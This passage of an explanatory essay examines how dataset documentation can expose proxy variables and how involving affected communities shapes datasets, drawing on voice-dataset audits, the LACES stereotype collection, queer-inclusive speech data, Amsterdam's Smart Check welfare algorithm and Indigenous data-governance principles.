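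Hutiri and colleagues applied TEDI to 114 datasets that include human voices. They found 77 through the website Papers with Code, keeping only those with more than ten citations, and added the rest from related papers and their own knowledge of the field. Voice recordings are relevant to proxies because, as the researchers note, a voice can reveal the speaker's identity, health and emotional state. A dataset can therefore contain this information without having a column for it.

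Most of the documentation described how well the data served their technical purpose. Among the ethical topics, only ownership and licensing came up for more than half of the datasets. Results depended heavily on how the makers had collected the data:

| How the makers got their main material | Share of datasets | Ethical topics in the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Took it from the web in bulk | 30% | Almost nothing beyond licensing |
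| Derived it from an existing dataset | 25% | Privacy and consent largely absent |
| Recorded or collected it from people directly | 23% | More than half mention who is represented |
| Crowdsourced it | 11% | Just under half mention who is represented |

Most of the largest datasets, those with more than 1,000 hours of recordings, also came from the web. So developers who want the most data will often have less information about whose voices they are using.

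Even these results overstate how complete the documentation is. Hutiri and colleagues counted a whole topic as covered if just one of its questions got a "yes", and consent, for example, had nine questions. The sample leans towards speech research and may miss recent datasets that few people have cited yet. Still, the gaps resemble those in the image datasets from 1994 to 2020 described earlier. Scheuerman, who led that study, also worked on TEDI.

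None of this shows whether questions about proxies lead to fairer models. To find out, a researcher could give several teams of developers the same eviction records. Some teams would get no documentation, some an ordinary datasheet, and some a datasheet with the four questions answered. The researcher could then compare how much each team's model marks down eastern tenants who pay their rent.

### What the makers don't know

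People can't document a proxy they haven't noticed. The Data Nutrition Project's *The Dataset Nutrition Label* explains that whoever creates a label is responsible for identifying its alerts. The employees who wrote the risk profile for Dutch student grants relied on experience and common sense. On a documentation form, they would probably have written that none of their three criteria concerned ethnic origin.

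Gebru and colleagues concede that finding an unwanted bias often takes demographic information that a dataset's makers don't have, and sometimes can't collect without intruding on people's privacy. Figures for a whole group may be available instead. For example, nobody recorded the demographics of each person in the Enron emails, a widely used collection of messages from a bankrupt American company, but overall figures exist for the company's workforce.

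The designers' main answer is to have writers disclose their uncertainty. McMillan-Major and Bender want writers to say explicitly when they don't know something, and Alderman and colleagues recommend disclosing a limitation whenever a writer is unsure whether it matters. For example, writing "We have not checked whether landlord reveals race" is useful because a buyer then knows what to test.

McMillan-Major and Bender also suggest a mock interview, in which someone from outside the project turns each part of the form into a question for a team member. An outsider is more likely to ask why landlords in the east file so many cases. People who appear in the data may recognise proxies that both the outsider and the team member would miss.

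### Uses that nobody planned

A form completed when a dataset is released can't cover every later use. This is a serious problem for proxies, because the same column can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. Alderman and colleagues encountered this problem while drafting their recommendations and concluded that people can't think clearly about bias in data without a defined use, so they wrote separate recommendations for dataset makers and users.

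The Nutrition Label's alerts are the most practical response so far. If the eviction records had such a label, it would show a warning about filings to readers who selected "screen applicants" but not to those who selected "offer legal help". Each alert's colour shows whether there is a known way to deal with the problem. A red alert, for example about missing data, means there is no known way.

A label includes warnings only for uses that someone has thought of. Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that a use missing from the label could cause harm that the label doesn't mention. A label written for legal-aid offices might have no warning about filings, and a screening company could wrongly conclude that the filings are safe to use. The designers advise anyone with an unlisted use to consult experts in the subject. This is sensible, but the people who most need the advice see no problem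 with their use, so they may not follow it.

### Short forms and long ones

Forms take time, and busy people answer them carelessly. Gebru and colleagues saw this when they tested an early version of their form with product teams, who tended to avoid its separate section on legal and ethical matters. The researchers dropped the section, moved its questions to the relevant stages of work, and replaced questions about legal compliance with questions about facts. The wording and order of a form's questions can therefore affect how much people disclose.

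Data x Direction reports in *Data Tools* that the online tool for making a Nutrition Label has 51 questions. The argument for badges is that a developer comparing ten datasets won't read ten sets of full answers. But a badge about subpopulations allows only "yes" or "no", and those answers hid most of the problems in the eviction records. The label's designers try to provide both brevity and detail by putting badges on top and longer answers underneath.

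Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the writing of datasheets because they want makers to reflect on their choices, ideally before collecting any data, while they can still change course. A program could list the columns in the eviction records and count the blanks, but someone would have to supply the fact that eastern landlords file early. Hutiri and colleagues hope to automate the extraction of answers from documentation that people have already written. That would help auditors, and makers would still have to think through their choices.

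### Credit that a dataset hasn't earned

A completed form can support a claim of neutrality, even one its writer didn't intend to make. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet isn't proof of what a dataset contains. Chmielinski and colleagues call the worst case "ethics-washing", in which someone uses a label to make a dataset with known faults look respectable. They thought this was impossible with the second version of their label but possible with later ones.

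The risk may have grown now that the Data Nutrition Project offers to build certified labels for companies' private datasets. This is valuable because it lets an outside team see data that the public can't. But the company has an interest in how its label reads, so readers should be able to find out who decided which alerts to include.

Dataset makers also have reasons to leave information out of their documentation. Gebru and colleagues point out that an honest datasheet can expose an organisation to lawsuits, and one of Orr and Crawford's interviewees said that authors who admit limitations get more rejections. Alderman and colleagues want to reverse this incentive. They argue that every dataset has limitations, so readers should value it when makers admit them and should treat missing information as a limitation too. This will work only if journals, regulators and buyers adopt the same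 attitude.

In the meantime, readers can trust answers less when they come without evidence. TEDI's distinction between "yes" and "yes with evidence or justification" would suit proxy questions. The screening company could provide evidence by publishing the table of late rent, filings and lost homes. A tenants' group could then check the filings against court records.

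## What does involving affected communities reveal about a dataset?

The people in a dataset often know things about it that its makers don't, as one would expect from Haraway's argument about situated knowledge. For example, tenants in the east of the city would know from the letters they get, without seeing court records, that their landlords file for eviction as soon as the rent is late. Whether the makers learn any of this depends on when they consult these people and how much say they give them.

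### Five degrees of involvement

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder, with more power for the public on each higher rung. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects current ways of sorting participation in AI to Arnstein's ladder. Here are five degrees, each with the question that a dataset's record should answer:

| Degree | What people can do | Question for the record |
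|---|---|---|
| Informed | Read about what the makers decided | Whom did the makers tell, and before or after which decisions? |
| Consulted | Object and make suggestions | Who gave advice, at what stage, and which advice did the makers reject? |
| Paid to contribute | Supply or label the data | Who did the work, for how much, and could they change the task? |
| Deciding jointly | Vote on decisions or block them | Which decisions needed their agreement, and did they ever refuse it? |
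| Controlling the data | Set the terms and turn users away | Who can refuse access or withdraw the data, and what has changed because they did? |

Payment is a poor guide to a person's place on the ladder, because someone hired to read sentences into a microphone usually can't change them and so may have less influence than an unpaid adviser.

The tenant-screening company could truthfully write "we consulted tenants" in its documentation even if it had held one meeting after training the model and changed nothing. A more useful entry would be: "Before choosing a label, we met twelve tenants from the east. They told us that landlords there file early, so we replaced filings with unpaid rent." *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes ParticipAIte, a database that collects some of these details. Its form covers each group's role, who started the project and how the team recruited people.

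Researchers often give participants little authority. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviewed 59 works that used imagined futures to explore new technology. In 21 of them, participants only gave feedback or chose among options the researchers had written. In 17, they helped create something, but with less authority than the researchers.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 projects in which affected people had a documented way to influence an AI system. They mostly helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often helped develop or train the model. The catalogue can't show how common such influence is, because it leaves out projects where people had none and Mushkani searched mainly in English and German.

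### Stereotypes from fifteen countries

A text that mentions piscola, a drink of pisco and cola, probably comes from Chile. A developer elsewhere might never think of the word as an input proxy for nationality, but Chileans would. The word appears in LACES, a collection of associations that Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*.

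They built it with 83 people from 15 countries, some at a workshop and others at an online hackathon. The software showed each person a nationality and an attribute, such as Brazil and "make strangers feel like family", and the person rated from 1 to 5 how well known the association was in their region. People could then add another attribute for that nationality, or another nationality for that attribute. Others could rate each addition immediately. The software prioritised pairs about people's own communities and pairs that few people had rated yet.

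LACES contains 4,789 associations, covering 120 identities and 842 attributes. About 30% of its concepts had no close match in five other collections. The figure was 20% for SeeGULL, which used language models to propose stereotypes and people to check them. HESEIA, an earlier collection that some of the same researchers made with Latin American schools, reached 28%, but it took about 8,535 hours of participants' time, compared with about 300 for LACES.

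An association that people recognise is not necessarily a proxy. LACES lists "rigid minded" as an association with Germans, though it may describe few of them. A developer would have to check each entry against data, but wouldn't have thought to check many of them without the list.

Ivetta and colleagues also tested methods for making language models less biased. One method, which prompts a model to identify invalid assumptions before it answers, cut measured bias by 61% to 95% on older collections but by only 43% on LACES. They conclude that such methods work poorly on regional knowledge. That may be right, but part of the measured bias is probably general knowledge. They asked models which country goes with an attribute and treated "unknown" as the unbiased answer. Food is the largest topic in LACES, and another entry pairs Cuba with Fidel Castro, a connection a model can make without stereotyping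 anybody.

People's ratings of their own country also need careful interpretation. They rated positive attributes 4.27 on average and negative ones 3.51, compared with 3.53 and 3.43 for other countries. Ivetta and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to confirm unflattering stereotypes about themselves. But people rated negative attributes about as highly for their own country as for others, so they may instead have been generous with the positive ones.

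### Voices that don't fit the form

Ivetta and colleagues asked people what the associations were. Most makers of speech datasets decide the categories first and then ask people to choose one, which can leave out the people those categories fit worst.

*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, September 2026) audits six English speech datasets that developers are likely to use to test for unequal performance. It compares them with two datasets made by and with queer people, a term it uses for the whole LGBTQIA+ community. Speech datasets commonly record gender but not sexual orientation, so the audit could count only people whose recorded gender identity marked them as queer.

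| Dataset | Speakers | Gender labels | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 94,911 | One of four categories | 0% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | About 5,567 | One of five categories | 1.44% |
| Fairspeech | 593 | Male or female in the released data | 0% |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | Speakers' own words | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | Male or female | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Male or female | 0% |
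| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | Speakers' own words | 45% |
| MAGES | 14 | Speakers' own words | 100% |

The 0.82% in Edinburgh Accents is one person. Common Voice is 778 times as large and open to anyone with a microphone and an internet connection, but has nobody in this column. Sheppard and colleagues take this as evidence that collecting more data doesn't by itself bring in a small or stigmatised group.

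The form may partly explain the audit's count of zero. Common Voice lets speakers choose only one of "male/masculine", "female/feminine", "non-binary" and "transgender", so the audit doesn't count a transgender woman who chooses "female/feminine" as transgender. In the transmasculine dataset, where people could describe themselves, some combined trans, non-binary and masculine in one answer. An analyst can't find this fault in Common Voice's data, because every entry is a permitted answer.

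Better labels would also carry a risk. A voice can act as an input proxy for sexual orientation or gender identity, and a large set of recordings labelled "queer" could help someone train a program to identify queer people. So anyone who wants to use MAGES must first meet its lead researcher and explain what they intend to do. The transmasculine recordings are freely available but meant only for clinical work, such as voice coaching.

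Communities don't all want the same protection. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, a companion paper by Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), describes StammerTalk, a collection of stuttered speech started by researchers who stutter. The speakers wanted it made public. The paper suggests questions for a community to settle before recording anyone, including how people can withdraw their recordings later and who might be left out. For example, a team that recruited through Queer in AI, a network of researchers, would get mostly English speakers from richer countries.

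The audit covers only eight datasets, including Meta's own Fairspeech and Casual Conversations, and the researchers all have ties to Meta. They worked from the datasets and earlier research, and recommend that someone now ask queer speakers directly.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam asked people directly about Smart Check, a system meant to decide which of their welfare applications the city should investigate. An investigator can demand bank statements or turn up at someone's home, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

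Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an earlier system in Rotterdam that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Amsterdam's designers began work in 2019 and tried to avoid such features. Their finished model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and they excluded postcodes as likely proxies for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

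In the autumn of 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council gave its formal advice in March 2022, which was to stop. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, it had three objections:

- Treating features such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate. (The council's letter put fraudulent applications at about 3%.)
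- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other features but carried on with the project. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, who sat on the council, said its members had distrusted the system from the start.

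The council first objected to an openly recorded attribute, but removing it didn't remove the bias. When the city tested the model on recent applications in 2022, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than people with it. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Nationality wasn't one of the model's inputs, so some of the inputs must have been proxies for it.

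The city chose to measure wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. As with COMPAS, the result depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the result reverses when errors are counted as a share of the people flagged. Among those with Dutch citizenship, 39.6% of flags were wrong, compared with 33.3% among those without.

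To correct the bias, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. The designers did the opposite for cases that didn't deserve investigation. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged, by the city's measure.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model in testing | Pilot |
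|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The correction worked in testing, but it didn't remove the bias against men and made the model worse for full-time parents. In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, and the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports can't fully explain why. It also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding those who deserved investigation. One likely cause is that more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

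The city gives a different account. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and the test for bias was inconclusive. The inconclusive bias test is plausible, since the pilot was small once split by group. The claimed improvement is harder to reconcile with the journalists' figures. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model had replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison.

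The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said the council, which the city abolished in 2024, had always called the existing process discriminatory.

The council had warned of discrimination, which did end the project, but nobody seems to have foreseen that the system would discriminate against women and Dutch citizens. The council's question about whether the city should build the system at all was more valuable. The training data couldn't help answer it because they recorded whether an investigator had found a mistake, but not how the investigation had affected the applicant. They also omitted everyone who was entitled to welfare but had never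 applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find those people.

Residents who were only informed learned much less. The Dutch Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the data and the safeguards. The city updated it in September 2025, but it still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive characteristic. It marks the system as out of use but omits the pilot's results and the council's advice.

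### Who decides where the data go?

The Participation Council could object to Smart Check but couldn't stop it. Indigenous researchers and organisations have argued for much stronger rights than this over data about their peoples. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, partly in response to the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Easy reuse benefits those who have the computers to process the data, and Indigenous peoples have often seen others profit from knowledge taken from them.

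CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Collective benefit means the community as a whole should gain from the data. Authority to control means the community decides how others collect, describe and use the data. Responsibility means users must show how their work supports the community, and ethics means putting people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including later reuse. Authority to control is the most demanding principle for a dataset's makers, because it allows the community to refuse collection or use of the data.

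Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from speakers of te reo Māori and used them to build speech recognition for the language. It keeps the recordings itself, under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires users to respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori. Documentation for this dataset could include who can refuse a user, which documentation for Common Voice could not.

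Communities can also have partial control over a dataset. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each had assembled 400 annotated photographs to help AI developers depict its members better. Each then wrote a licence for its photographs by adding clauses on credit, permitted uses and respectful representation to one of two standard licences. A worksheet let them rule out uses such as pornography and surveillance.

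Choksi and colleagues found that the organisations' memory of past harms, which a photo collection would not record, shaped how they governed their data. Other people had circulated pictures of disabled people as objects of pity or ridicule, and AI-generated "influencers" with Down syndrome had been used to sell sexual content.

The organisations chose the terms, but their contracts already called for the open release of the photographs. CC0, one of the two starting licences, gives up all control, so a ban on surveillance would contradict it. The organisations also worried about how to spot breaches and enforce the terms. Both are easier for a community that never hands over the files.

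### Participation for show

Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warn of "participation-washing", in which a project uses people's involvement to look fairer than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last meaning a genuine, long-term relationship.

The advisory council could not stop Smart Check. The city took its advice on features but rejected its advice to end the project. One remedy is to give such a council a veto. One argument against this is that its members were unelected, and welfare policy should be left to people whom voters can remove. That argument is weaker in Amsterdam because the elected city council learned of the project only in the month when the pilot was due to start. Even without a veto, the advisory council left a written objection that journalists and politicians could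 use later.

Unpaid labour is a problem even in well-intentioned projects. The LACES workshop covered participants' costs, about $450 each on average, but didn't pay them for their time. The hackathon offered computing credits, mentoring and co-authorship. Both were voluntary, but many contributors don't get that choice. People interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) were frustrated that whatever they published seemed to become training data. *Power to the People?* (2022) objects to calling this participation, since "to participate, requires knowing that one is participating."

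Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise participation as work. Paying participants is fairer than not paying them, but it doesn't give them a say. The organisations Choksi describes received money under the same contracts in which they were asked to publish.

Participants may also differ from the rest of their group. In Amsterdam, residents told the city that they knew too little about algorithms to give useful opinions, and openresearch.amsterdam cites an expert's view that better-educated and richer people are more inclined to take part. Of the LACES participants, 92% could read and write English. How much this matters depends on what the makers want to learn. One tenant is enough to reveal that landlords in the east file early, but the company would need a representative sample to find out how many tenants would accept a screening score.

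Participation is also slow and often produces small collections. Fourteen voices are too few to reliably measure how often a speech recogniser fails for non-binary people, let alone to train one. Small collections can still suggest what to look for in larger ones. LACES shows that carefully designed software can save a good deal of time, although stereotypes are easier to collect than recordings from people who have reason to distrust the collector.

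The evidence that participation makes datasets fairer is thin. Ivetta and colleagues compared LACES with other collections to see how much of it was new, not whether anyone benefited from it. People involved in StammerTalk said in a survey that they felt empowered, but that doesn't show that speech software now understands them better. Choksi and colleagues relied on only three project leads. Of these cases, Smart Check has the most detailed measurements, but neither the city nor the journalists report how the model would have performed if the council had never asked for changes.
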